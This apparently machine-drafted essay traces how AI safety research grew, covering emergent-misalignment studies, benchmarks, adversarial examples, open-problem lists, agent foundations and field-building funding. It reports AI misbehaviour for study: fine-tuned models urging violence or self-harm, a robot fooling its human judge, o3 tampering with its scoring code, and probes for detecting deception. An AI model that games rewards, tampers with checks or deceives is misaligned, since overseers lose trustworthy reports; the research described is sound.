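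Some shared tools are still expensive to make. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts jumbled together inside a model, and have to train a new one for each point in the model they want to study. In 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. The company says making the collection took about 15 percent of the computing power used to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Few university groups could afford that much computing, but they can download the collection.

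Neuronpedia is a public website that lets people study the features found by sparse autoencoders without writing code. A visitor can look up a feature, read the passages that activate it most strongly, and turn it up or down to see how the model's answers change. Visitors can also link to a feature, so people who disagree about what it represents can look at the same evidence.

Gemma Scope spares researchers from training their own sparse autoencoders, but it also encourages them to study Gemma 2 and to use sparse autoencoders. If nobody checks other model families, researchers could mistake a feature that appears only in Gemma 2 for a general fact about language models.

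### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case in AI safety of shared tools starting a line of research. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow bad task can make it behave badly in general. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, when asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and told users to electrocute themselves.

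GPT-4o is a closed model, so only OpenAI could look inside it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did so in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025). They reproduced the effect and also got it by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature for a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the badly trained models behave better. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misbehaviour caused by insecure code.

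In the same month, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues published model organisms of emergent misalignment, which are small open-weight models deliberately trained to show it. The smallest has about half a billion parameters. The team also published the training data, which consists of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Other researchers could study the models or use the data to make their own.

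Making a model organism takes little compute because researchers don't have to retrain the whole model. A network stores most of its weights in large tables. Retraining a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns means adjusting 25 million numbers. A method called LoRA keeps the original table fixed and adds the product of two thin tables, one with r columns and the other with r rows, so researchers adjust only 10,000 × r numbers. At r = 32, a common setting, that is 320,000 numbers, or about 1.3 percent of the original. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment even with r = 1.

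Domingues and colleagues, writing in November 2026, cite about twenty follow-up studies. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cite others, which bring the total above thirty. The true number is probably higher because all three lists are selective. Many of the studies use the shared data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), for example, compared models trained on the medical, financial and sports advice and found that 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of their answers to unrelated questions, respectively, were misaligned.

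Follow-up studies have corrected the original account. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on insecure code. They trained each model twice with different random starting conditions and compared the results with those of a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect both times, and three more showed it once. The effect tended to appear late in training, and in five of the seven runs that showed it, stopping early prevented it while preserving at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task.

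The half-billion-weight organisms were trained on different data, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with theirs. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study in which a 32-billion-weight model showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, but about 42 percent after training on bad medical data. Li and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, found that the format of the data also matters. They rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Across the three converted datasets, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average.

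Li and colleagues also tested an earlier claim that badly trained models all change in much the same way inside. They compared "misalignment directions", each of which is the average difference between a model's activations when it answers badly and when it answers well. Two directions have a similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In one open model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it misbehave more. The earlier claim had looked general partly because all three shared datasets consist of people asking for advice and getting bad answers. A community that relies on one set of materials can easily make this mistake, but because the materials were public, an outside team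 could find it.

Li and colleagues conclude that the effect is ordinary generalisation, and that the idea of an evil persona taking over is misleading. They used the original model's activations, before any bad training, to measure how close each of 822 test questions was to the training data. The trained model tended to behave worse on questions closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour across twelve combinations of model and data.

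Some results have turned out to depend on accidental properties of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found that a few good examples erased the misbehaviour almost immediately, but later traced most of this effect to differences in answer length. With the lengths matched, the researchers could make the models misaligned and then well-behaved again several times. Wang and colleagues' rapid realignment of GPT-4o may deserve the same check. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) showed that harmless but odd data can also cause misalignment at a low rate. Training on unusual aesthetic tastes produced 5.9 percent misaligned answers, compared with the 4.0 percent another team had reported for insecure code.

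The scoring method spread along with the models and data. Another language model scores each answer out of 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. Betley and colleagues' best-known result, that 20 percent of answers were misaligned, came from eight questions they had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent. Collecting more answers to the same eight questions would not have revealed this difference.

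Domingues and colleagues found that most later studies still used much the same scoring, with fewer than ten to about fifty questions. They built a replacement with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They applied it to eight open models and thirteen training datasets, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could misbehave in quite different ways. However, they trained each combination only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein showed that a second run can give different results.

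### Shared scoring

A benchmark is a shared test with a public score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four components: a prediction problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a way of measuring success, and a public ranking. In the MNIST benchmark, for instance, the problem is to recognise handwritten digits. Programs learn from 60,000 images, and their score is the share of 10,000 other images that they label correctly.

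The statistician David Donoho helped popularize the name "common task framework" for this arrangement. As Donoho describes it, competitors all receive the same training data, and a referee scores their programs on data they have never seen. DARPA, the American military's research agency, established the practice in AI by requiring it of the teams it funded. Machine-learning researchers also built up a shared stock of data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces much of it to a public repository of downloadable datasets that David Aha set up as a graduate student.

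A benchmark makes it easier to persuade people, because an unknown team with a strange method does not have to convince anyone that its theory is sound if its program makes fewer mistakes than the others. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, overcame its poor reputation this way. He thinks the community might have taken many more years to accept it without striking results on ImageNet, a large benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. This is a participant's judgement, and nobody can test it.

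The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson accept that benchmarks sped up machine learning by showing scientists what to work on, letting newcomers contribute quickly, and making progress visible to funders. But they argue that benchmarks also turned the field into an "epistemic monoculture", in which nearly everyone pursues knowledge the same way. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites their observation that several rival methods faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks that reward accuracy, which deep learning researchers can reliably raise with bigger models and more data. If only a record score earns a prestigious publication, the safest choice for researchers is to improve a proven method slightly.

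The rival methods may also have faded because they were worse at tasks people cared about, in which case the benchmarks correctly favoured the better methods. Koch and Peterson's argument is strongest for goals that the score leaves out, such as explaining an answer or using less energy. Benchmark rankings are also less reliable than they look. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites evidence that the winner often depends on which test set the organisers chose, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported improvement. Interpretability researchers have struggled to agree on any score, even for sparse autoencoders.

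### Adversarial examples

Research on adversarial examples shows both effects of a shared standard. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, an altered picture of a cat may still look like a cat to a person, while the classifier labels it a lorry.

Researchers needed to define "slightly". Suppose an image consists of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), and the attacker adds a change δᵢ to each one. The most common rule is

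|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

so the attacker may alter every number in the image, but none of them by more than ε. For small colour photographs the usual value of ε is 8/255, or about 3 percent of the full range.

Such small changes can work because they add up. Imagine a very simple classifier that multiplies each number in the image by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every number by ε in the harmful direction shifts the total by

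ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A 32-by-32-pixel colour image contains 3,072 numbers. With ε at 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average size of a weight, the same as switching 96 typical numbers from fully dark to fully bright. Real classifiers are more complicated, but many behave roughly like this one when the changes are small.

Under this rule, researchers could compare defences by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the worst permitted change. Nobody can try every possible change, so researchers run a program that searches for a harmful one. A weak search makes a poor defence look good. Researchers repeatedly broke published defences by using a better search under the same limit. Without an agreed limit, the defenders could have replied that the attackers had changed the rules.

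But few real attackers have to obey this rule. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Someone who wants to get a pirated film past an automatic filter can crop it or add a border, because viewers will put up with visible changes. Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that anyone who presents such work as security research should, as a "bare minimum", give a rough outline of at least one realistic situation in which the rules apply. They accepted that researchers should also consider future threats.

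The small-change rule is reasonable to defend as a first step. A classifier that can't withstand invisible changes is unlikely to withstand visible ones, and even the simple version of the problem has been hard to solve. In 2024 the best published defences still failed on about a quarter of the images in a standard set of small photographs when changes were kept within the usual limit. The rule is also useful for studying how networks see differently from people, whether or not there is an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues' criticism applies to the claim that progress under the rule makes real systems safer.

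By 2026 this research was no longer the centre of AI safety. Interpretability had overtaken it in number of conference papers, and much of the newer work on misleading inputs is about language models. Attackers write prompts that get around a model's safety training, or hide instructions in a web page the model reads while doing a task for someone else. These threats are real, so the work largely meets Gilmer and colleagues' demand, but it has no accepted equivalent of ε. An attacker may use any words, at almost any length, and try as many times as the system allows. Two teams reporting how often a defence holds may therefore have tested it against attackers with very different amounts of time and money.

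## Lists of open problems

Experts who publish a list of open problems break a vague aim into questions that a newcomer can start on. "Understand what a neural network computes" is too vague, but a student could spend two weeks finding out how one small network sorts four numbers. The list also shows newcomers which results the experts would value. Because the wording of each question is fixed in advance, people can usually agree later on who answered it.

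### Hilbert and Erdős

The most famous list is by David Hilbert, a mathematician at Göttingen. He presented ten problems to a congress in Paris in August 1900 and published all 23 soon afterwards. He wanted a problem to be clear and difficult, "yet not completely inaccessible, lest it mock at our efforts".

Some of Hilbert's 23 problems were much more precise than others. The third was to prove that two solids with flat faces can have the same volume even if neither can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled as the other. Max Dehn, a student of Hilbert's, proved this within about a year. The sixth was to axiomatize physics, and nobody can say exactly what would count as finishing that. Hermann Weyl, another of Hilbert's students, later wrote that solving one of the problems admitted a mathematician to the "honors class" of the profession.

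Hilbert's influence is easy to exaggerate, because several of the problems were already famous. The eighth problem includes the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that dates from 1859. The Clay Mathematics Institute put it on another list in 2000, with a $1 million prize for each of seven problems. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven by the start of 2026. According to djbinder (2026) in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models on 20 November 2026.

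According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. He never wrote them up as a single list. He often offered a cash prize, from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for a problem he thought important.

Erdős posed one of his first serious problems in 1931, when he was 18. It asks how small N can be if n different whole numbers, none larger than N, are chosen so that no two selections from them have the same total. The first n powers of two work, and the largest of them is 2^(n−1), so four numbers need go no higher than 8. Choosing 3, 5, 6 and 7 is slightly better. Erdős conjectured that such savings are limited, so that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. A teenager can understand the question, but it stayed open for 95 years.

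Paul Erdős's open problems were scattered over more than 1,000 papers until Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician, began collecting them on a website in early 2023. Bloom had to choose a sensible reading of the problems that Erdős had stated ambiguously. After he added a comment section in August 2025, people without academic posts began to take part. Wouter van Doorn, who worked for a customer service company and had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics, posted progress on problem 1102 that November. Terence Tao, one of the best-known mathematicians alive, thought he had found a flaw, but van Doorn convinced him that the argument was sound, and the two went on to collaborate.

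### The Erdős list as a test for AI

The website also gave AI researchers a ready supply of questions. Most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which are more accessible to language models than other areas. Some of the problems are much easier than others, so even a weak system may solve a few.

The early successes were questionable. On Christmas Day 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, announced an AI solution to problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that problem 397 had appeared in a Chinese olympiad selection test in 2012. In January 2026 Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro and a proof-writing system called Aristotle on problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution. But according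 to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the site's statement of the problem was vague, and it was unclear what Erdős had meant.

Counts of solved problems were uncertain for similar reasons. That January, a team led by Google DeepMind tried 700 conjectures that the site listed as open and found solutions to 13. Quanta counts four of these solutions as new and nine as forgotten old ones, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five as new and eight as old. In May, another DeepMind team reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) counts only four of the problems as unambiguously resolved, because the nine statements included variants and parts of larger problems.

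Bloom had criticised the use of his site as a benchmark because the problems differ so much in difficulty, importance and how much people had already worked on them. Many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. An exception was the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample using algebraic number theory. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

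To make a fairer test, Bloom picked 68 of the hardest and most interesting open conjectures before any AI system had solved them. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, at a cost of about $10,000 per solution, and the other four models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, costing more than $220,000 in all, Astra solved three more. One was the problem from 1931, where Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture by showing that for any fraction of 2^n, however small, some set with no repeated totals stays below it.

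Within weeks OpenAI had moved well beyond Erdős's problems, and on 6 October it released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it got results on roughly 9 percent. OpenAI classed 63 percent of the 372 as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Xiaolei Wu reported that the group theory section included almost all the major open problems in the field.

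### When machines solve the first projects

Supervisors have long given beginners open problems that are probably not very hard. Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, tested whether such problems still serve this purpose, using some from a paper by Melvyn Nathanson about sumsets. The sumset of a set of whole numbers contains every sum of two of its members, including a member added to itself. Nathanson had shown that every possible sumset size for a set of k numbers can be achieved using numbers no larger than 2^k − 1, and had asked whether a smaller limit would do. In 17 minutes, ChatGPT reduced the limit to a constant times k². For k = 20, this replaces about a million with a constant times 400.

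Gowers then moved to a harder version, on which Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student, had already made progress. In under two hours the model improved Rajagopal's result, and Gowers thought the improvement would make a reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis. Rajagopal found the main idea original and said he would have been proud to come up with it after a week or two of thought.

Gowers concluded that a beginner must now prove something that a language model cannot prove alone, although the beginner may use one to do it. He still sees value in struggling with problems, because people who have solved hard ones understand the process better and will probably use AI better too. Students can get this practice from textbook exercises, but solving an open problem also earned them a little credit, which is harder to replace. Henry Bradford, another respondent in Proofs and Prompts, worries that bright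 young people may no longer have enough reason to put in years of training.

Experienced mathematicians have reacted in different ways. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore". Van Doorn still enjoys simplifying and generalising what the models produce. Henry Wilton objected to the October release because open problems give mathematicians "structure, a yardstick for progress and long-term goals", and OpenAI had used up many of them at once. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release and complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) replied that the group did not speak for the whole community, though he also wants to keep human understanding central.

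Some areas may suffer less than combinatorics. Gowers points out that mathematicians in other areas often explore a set of related ideas without a fixed question in mind. Adamczewski and Bloom quote a similar remark by Daniel Litt, who often finds it harder to work out what a crucial lemma should state than to prove it. A student could still learn to find such lemmas, but that work is hard to set out as a list of problems.

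### Three lists in AI safety

AI safety researchers had a different reason to write lists. Unlike mathematicians, who already knew what a proof was, they had little agreement on what a result would look like. Researchers approached this problem differently in three lists. Six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. Neel Nanda began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in December 2022. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in 2025.

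| List | Typical entry | Can people check success? | Who took it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* | A kind of accident, with suggested experiments | In toy experiments, yes. In real systems, only partly. | Machine-learning researchers, including some of the authors |
| Nanda | A question about one small model or one behaviour | Usually, by altering parts of the model | Mostly newcomers, often with a mentor |
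| Sharkey and colleagues | A research area or a weakness in current methods | Rarely, without a further definition of success | Mostly established teams, including the authors' own |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei, Olah and their co-authors, uses a cleaning robot as its running example. One of its five problems is "How can we ensure that the cleaning robot won't game its reward function?" For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its camera. Another problem is how to oversee a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or effort.

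Paul Christiano and Amodei, who had co-written the list, soon worked on the oversight problem. In 2017 they and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems by showing people pairs of short video clips of their behaviour and asking which was better. A second network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions served as the reward, so people judged only a small part of the behaviour. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. OpenAI later used the same approach to train language models to follow instructions, and it became standard in the industry.

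This progress led to the problem of reward gaming again. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and an object, so that the human judge thought it was grasping the object. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes tampered with the code that scored its work. Nine years after the list came out, researchers had plenty of real examples of the problem but no general solution. For a third problem, avoiding side effects such as knocking over a vase, researchers built small grid worlds and developed several ways to penalise irreversible changes. This problem seems to have attracted less work once attention moved to language models.

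Nanda wrote his list for people who wanted a problem they could start on soon. He graded the problems by difficulty and described his talk *concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability* as "in part an ad" for them. A reader made a *spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability* so that people could sort the problems by difficulty and avoid duplicating work. Others kept a shared tracker, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which has the same title as Sharkey and colleagues' review. The tracker has columns for finished work, work in progress and requests for help. People report their own work there, so an empty row may mean that nobody has tried the problem or that someone tried it and didn't report it.

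One of the easier entries was "Sorting fixed-length lists", which meant training a small transformer to put numbers in order and working out how it does so. Mateusz Bagiński and Gabin Kolly worked on it at a weekend hackathon in January 2023 and found that a single attention head was enough. Another entry was about heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the score of the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The question was what these heads do in ordinary text. Later that year, Callum McDougall and colleagues, including Nanda, studied one of them and found that it mainly stops the model from repeating words. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head lowers that word's score, which usually helps because the repetition would often be a mistake.

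These are modest results, but a beginner could get one, and a more experienced researcher could tell whether it was right. But the list aged quickly. When Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own project ideas about a year and a half later, it praised Nanda's list as very useful to people entering the field but said that many entries no longer reflected the frontier. AI agents can presumably now do many of the easiest ones too, so mentors in interpretability would face Gowers's difficulty.

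Sharkey and colleagues wrote for a wider audience. The 29 authors came from companies, universities and non-profits, and Apollo Research combined their views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. One heading reads "Current decomposition methods lack solid theoretical foundations". This is a fair complaint about how researchers split a network into parts, but it does not specify what a solid foundation would be. In 2025, Sharkey and others responded with methods that split a network's weights instead of its activations. They tried to write the weights as a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which matter for any given input. They first tested the idea on toy models where they knew the right answer.

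Another of the review's aims was to "monitor AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behavior". Within weeks, three of its authors and a colleague at Apollo Research published a test of whether probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, can detect deception. When they set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary chats, it caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers in their tests. They still judged it too weak to be a robust defence. They must have started this work before the review appeared, so the review did not cause it. Experts who write lists often describe what they are already doing, so it is hard to credit a list with the results that follow.

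### Agent foundations

A good agenda does not guarantee growth. In 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out the agenda for agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, which began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They thought that making a very capable AI system safe first required explaining what good reasoning and good decisions would be for a machine. Standard decision theory treats an agent as standing outside the world, like a person playing a video game, but a real machine is a small part of the world it reasons about, people can copy it, and it may be able to rewrite its own program.

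One of the problems was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to check. Ordinary probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, even before anyone has checked it. But a person who has not calculated the trillionth digit of pi should give about a one in ten chance that it is a 7. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors proposed a criterion for doing this well. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. A reasoner meets the criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited loss. They proved that an algorithm can meet it, but the algorithm is much too slow to use.

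Researchers in agent foundations could pose precise questions and check the answers. They also had workshops, local groups and, from 2015, their own online forum. Donors supported MIRI, and in 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy granted it $3.75 million over three years. Yet probably no more than a few dozen people were ever employed in the field.

Perhaps the problems were too hard for beginners to make progress on. Researchers in agent foundations often have to find the right definition before they can prove anything, as in the market criterion, and nobody knows how to teach that reliably. The subject also offers few experiments. A student of interpretability can delete part of a network and see what changes in an afternoon. A student of idealised agents may work for months without learning whether an idea is any good. This cannot be the whole explanation, because string theory grew into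 a large, connected field with almost no experiments.

String theorists had university posts and doctoral students, but MIRI had few such ties to universities. Its researchers published much of their work on their own site and forums. In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked academics and its own advisers to review some of MIRI's papers, and judged the output comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Open Philanthropy increased its support the next year, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher thought very highly of MIRI's work on logical probabilities. Good results could therefore impress outsiders, but MIRI made this harder in 2018 by deciding to keep most new research private by default.

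In December 2020 MIRI wrote that a separate research programme, begun in 2017 and kept mostly private, had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would now come before research, saying that technical alignment work was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. That June MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team. In 2025 Soares and MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published a book calling for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

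If MIRI was right that time was short, it was sensible to leave a slow subject, and the subject's small size in 2024 doesn't show that the field was badly organised. But the belief that time was short explains why people left better than it explains why so few had joined by 2018, when many researchers expected to have decades. The shortage of academic posts and of small first projects fits those early years better. Nobody can tell from a single case how much each factor contributed.

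The work has continued outside MIRI, in small groups and among independent researchers. Vanessa Kosoy, formerly at MIRI, has been developing a theory of agents based on the mathematics of learning. John Wentworth and David Lorell study when two observers who model the same world must divide it into the same concepts. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the founders of developmental interpretability, helped organise ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, in Berkeley in 2024. Ties to universities may be improving. Aaronson had announced a course on alignment theory at the University of Texas at Austin by October 2026. AI systems that prove theorems could speed up the research, though somebody would still have to decide which theorems matter.

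### How lists go wrong

A list of open problems reflects the assumptions of the people who wrote it. Hilbert's tenth problem asked for a procedure to decide whether any given equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers, and Hilbert assumed that one existed. In the 1930s logicians defined exactly what a procedure is, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure can decide this for every equation. Hilbert's assumption did little harm because the question was precise enough for someone to prove the assumption wrong. Researchers can spend much longer on a vague question that rests on a mistaken assumption.

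*Concrete Problems* assumed that the systems to worry about would resemble a robot learning by trial and error. Reward hacking remained relevant when the field moved to language models, because companies train those partly by trial and error too. Although Olah helped write the paper, its five problems did not include transparency, the question of what a complex system is doing internally. The paper mentioned transparency as a neighbouring topic, alongside privacy and fairness. By 2023 that question, under the name interpretability, had become the largest topic among safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences, so anyone who treated the 2016 list as complete would have missed it.

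People who compile lists also favour questions that fit into a sentence or two. Hilbert included little topology, although Henri Poincaré had laid the foundations of algebraic topology five years earlier and topology became one of the most productive areas of twentieth-century mathematics. Erdős problems may now get more than their share of attention. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found that 14 of 50 results on open problems in a sample of AI-assisted papers were explicitly related to Erdős. His problems are only a small part of mathematics, but Bloom had put them in one place, and most are short enough to paste into a chatbot. In interpretability, a tidy question about sorting numbers has a similar appeal, but a student who answers it may learn very little about how a large language model works.

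## Money, training and jobs

A student can work on an open problem at weekends without pay, but to continue for years, most people need an income and supervisors who have time for them. Volunteers also burn out, as Distill's editors did. Max Delbrück could organise the phage group partly because the Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary. In Mullins's model, a lasting specialty needs regular training and regular posts. Training and jobs have to grow together, because people who learn a subject but can't find a job in it will leave the field.

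Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, studied how donors had tried to build up young fields. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, which was then starting to fund research on the risks of AI, and he favoured fields that resembled that research and had useful written histories. He found that donors have tried most of the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, and that these often work. His choice of cases may make the methods look more effective than they are, since fields that died early seldom have good histories. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and warns that his impressions of the other fields are more likely to be mistaken.

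### Bioethics

Until the 1960s, American doctors were presumed to be the authorities on medical ethics. Then new procedures such as heart transplants raised ethical questions, as did scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Most doctors did not want to spend time on these questions, but theologians and philosophers took them up full-time and began to call themselves bioethicists. They were available when government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s.

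Bioethicists took on a role in medical ethics that few doctors had filled. From 1903 into the 1970s, the American Medical Association let each doctor interpret its ethical principles. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools required one. Doctors had written no textbooks for such a course, so teachers used one by two bioethicists.

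Muehlhauser estimates that the field's early funders spent $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Much of the money went to two centres. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, which ran workshops, hosted visiting scholars and published what became the leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Its early staff wrote much of the Belmont Report, an influential statement of principles for research on human subjects.

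The foundations paid people to think about the questions before any commission asked them, which few scholars could otherwise have afforded to do. They did not cause the scandals, the transplants or the doctors' lack of interest. Robert Baker, whose history Muehlhauser quotes at length, draws a comparison with Europe, where doctors faced the same new technology but their professional bodies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists remained second-tier authorities. The Dutch medical association, for instance, negotiated the rules on euthanasia without involving bioethicists in any major decision.

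Baker's comparison suggests that the vacant role mattered a great deal. It provides little evidence of how much the money mattered, because nobody has compared two countries with the same vacancy and different amounts of funding. Muehlhauser's impression is that American bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, though he thinks it is hard to know for sure. He adds that the donors "got lucky" in how large their effect was.

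### Law and economics

Law and economics applies economic reasoning to legal questions, such as which liability rule would prevent the most accidents. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Muehlhauser decided to spend less than ten hours on this history, and relies mainly on a 2008 book by the political scientist Steven Teles for the field's later growth.

Teles gives much of the credit to the organiser Henry Manne. Manne raised money for several-week seminars that taught economics to law professors, and later for courses that taught it to federal judges. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended one. He also set up fellowships for economists who wanted a law degree, and 16 of the 33 fellows went on to academic posts, mostly in law schools. The John M. Olin Foundation learned about the field from Manne and became its largest funder. It paid for programmes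 at Chicago, Yale and Harvard, and other law schools then felt they had to keep up. Between 1985 and 1989, Olin and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million.

The figures for judges and fellows cover only attendance and employment. A judge may have enjoyed the course and still decided cases as before. An economist willing to take a second degree was probably already interested in an academic career, and there are no figures for similar economists who did not get the fellowship.

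The subject also gave newcomers plenty of problems they could solve. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, compared the work to knocking over Coke bottles with a baseball bat, and joked that he got tenure for noticing that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. When results come that easily, a fellowship has a good chance of leading to a career. The same money would presumably have achieved less in agent foundations, where results are harder to get.

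Conservative donors had much less success with another project, a first generation of public-interest law firms that achieved little despite millions of dollars in funding. The firms were organised by region and depended on local businessmen, who abandoned free-market principles whenever government intervention benefited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz harshly criticised the firms in a report for one of the foundations. Several foundations then moved their money to groups with a different design, and two firms founded around 1990 won far more important cases. The federal courts had also become more conservative by then, so the new design may not fully explain their success.

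Muehlhauser's other cases vary just as much. The John A. Hartford Foundation had spent $451 million on American geriatrics by 2012, and the specialty already had journals and textbooks when the foundation began funding it. Environmentalism grew mostly through small donors and a sudden change in public opinion. The share of Americans who named pollution as a problem that deserved more government attention rose from 17 percent in 1965 to 53 percent in 1970. Philanthropists kept cryonics and molecular nanotechnology going for decades without making either grow much.

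ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also made AI safety seem urgent to many people whom no safety funder had ever paid. Most of the recent safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences have no known link to a dedicated safety organisation or its funders. Funders may still have mattered more than this suggests, because they paid for some of the early work that others now build on.

### From beginner to employee

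In early 2026, one way for a physicist finishing a doctorate to move into interpretability was to apply to the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a five-week course in London founded by the interpretability researcher Callum McDougall. ARENA received 571 applications for its summer course. Applicants took a coding test and then an interview, and 26 people finished the course. Twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were working towards one, some in subjects as distant as epidemiology.

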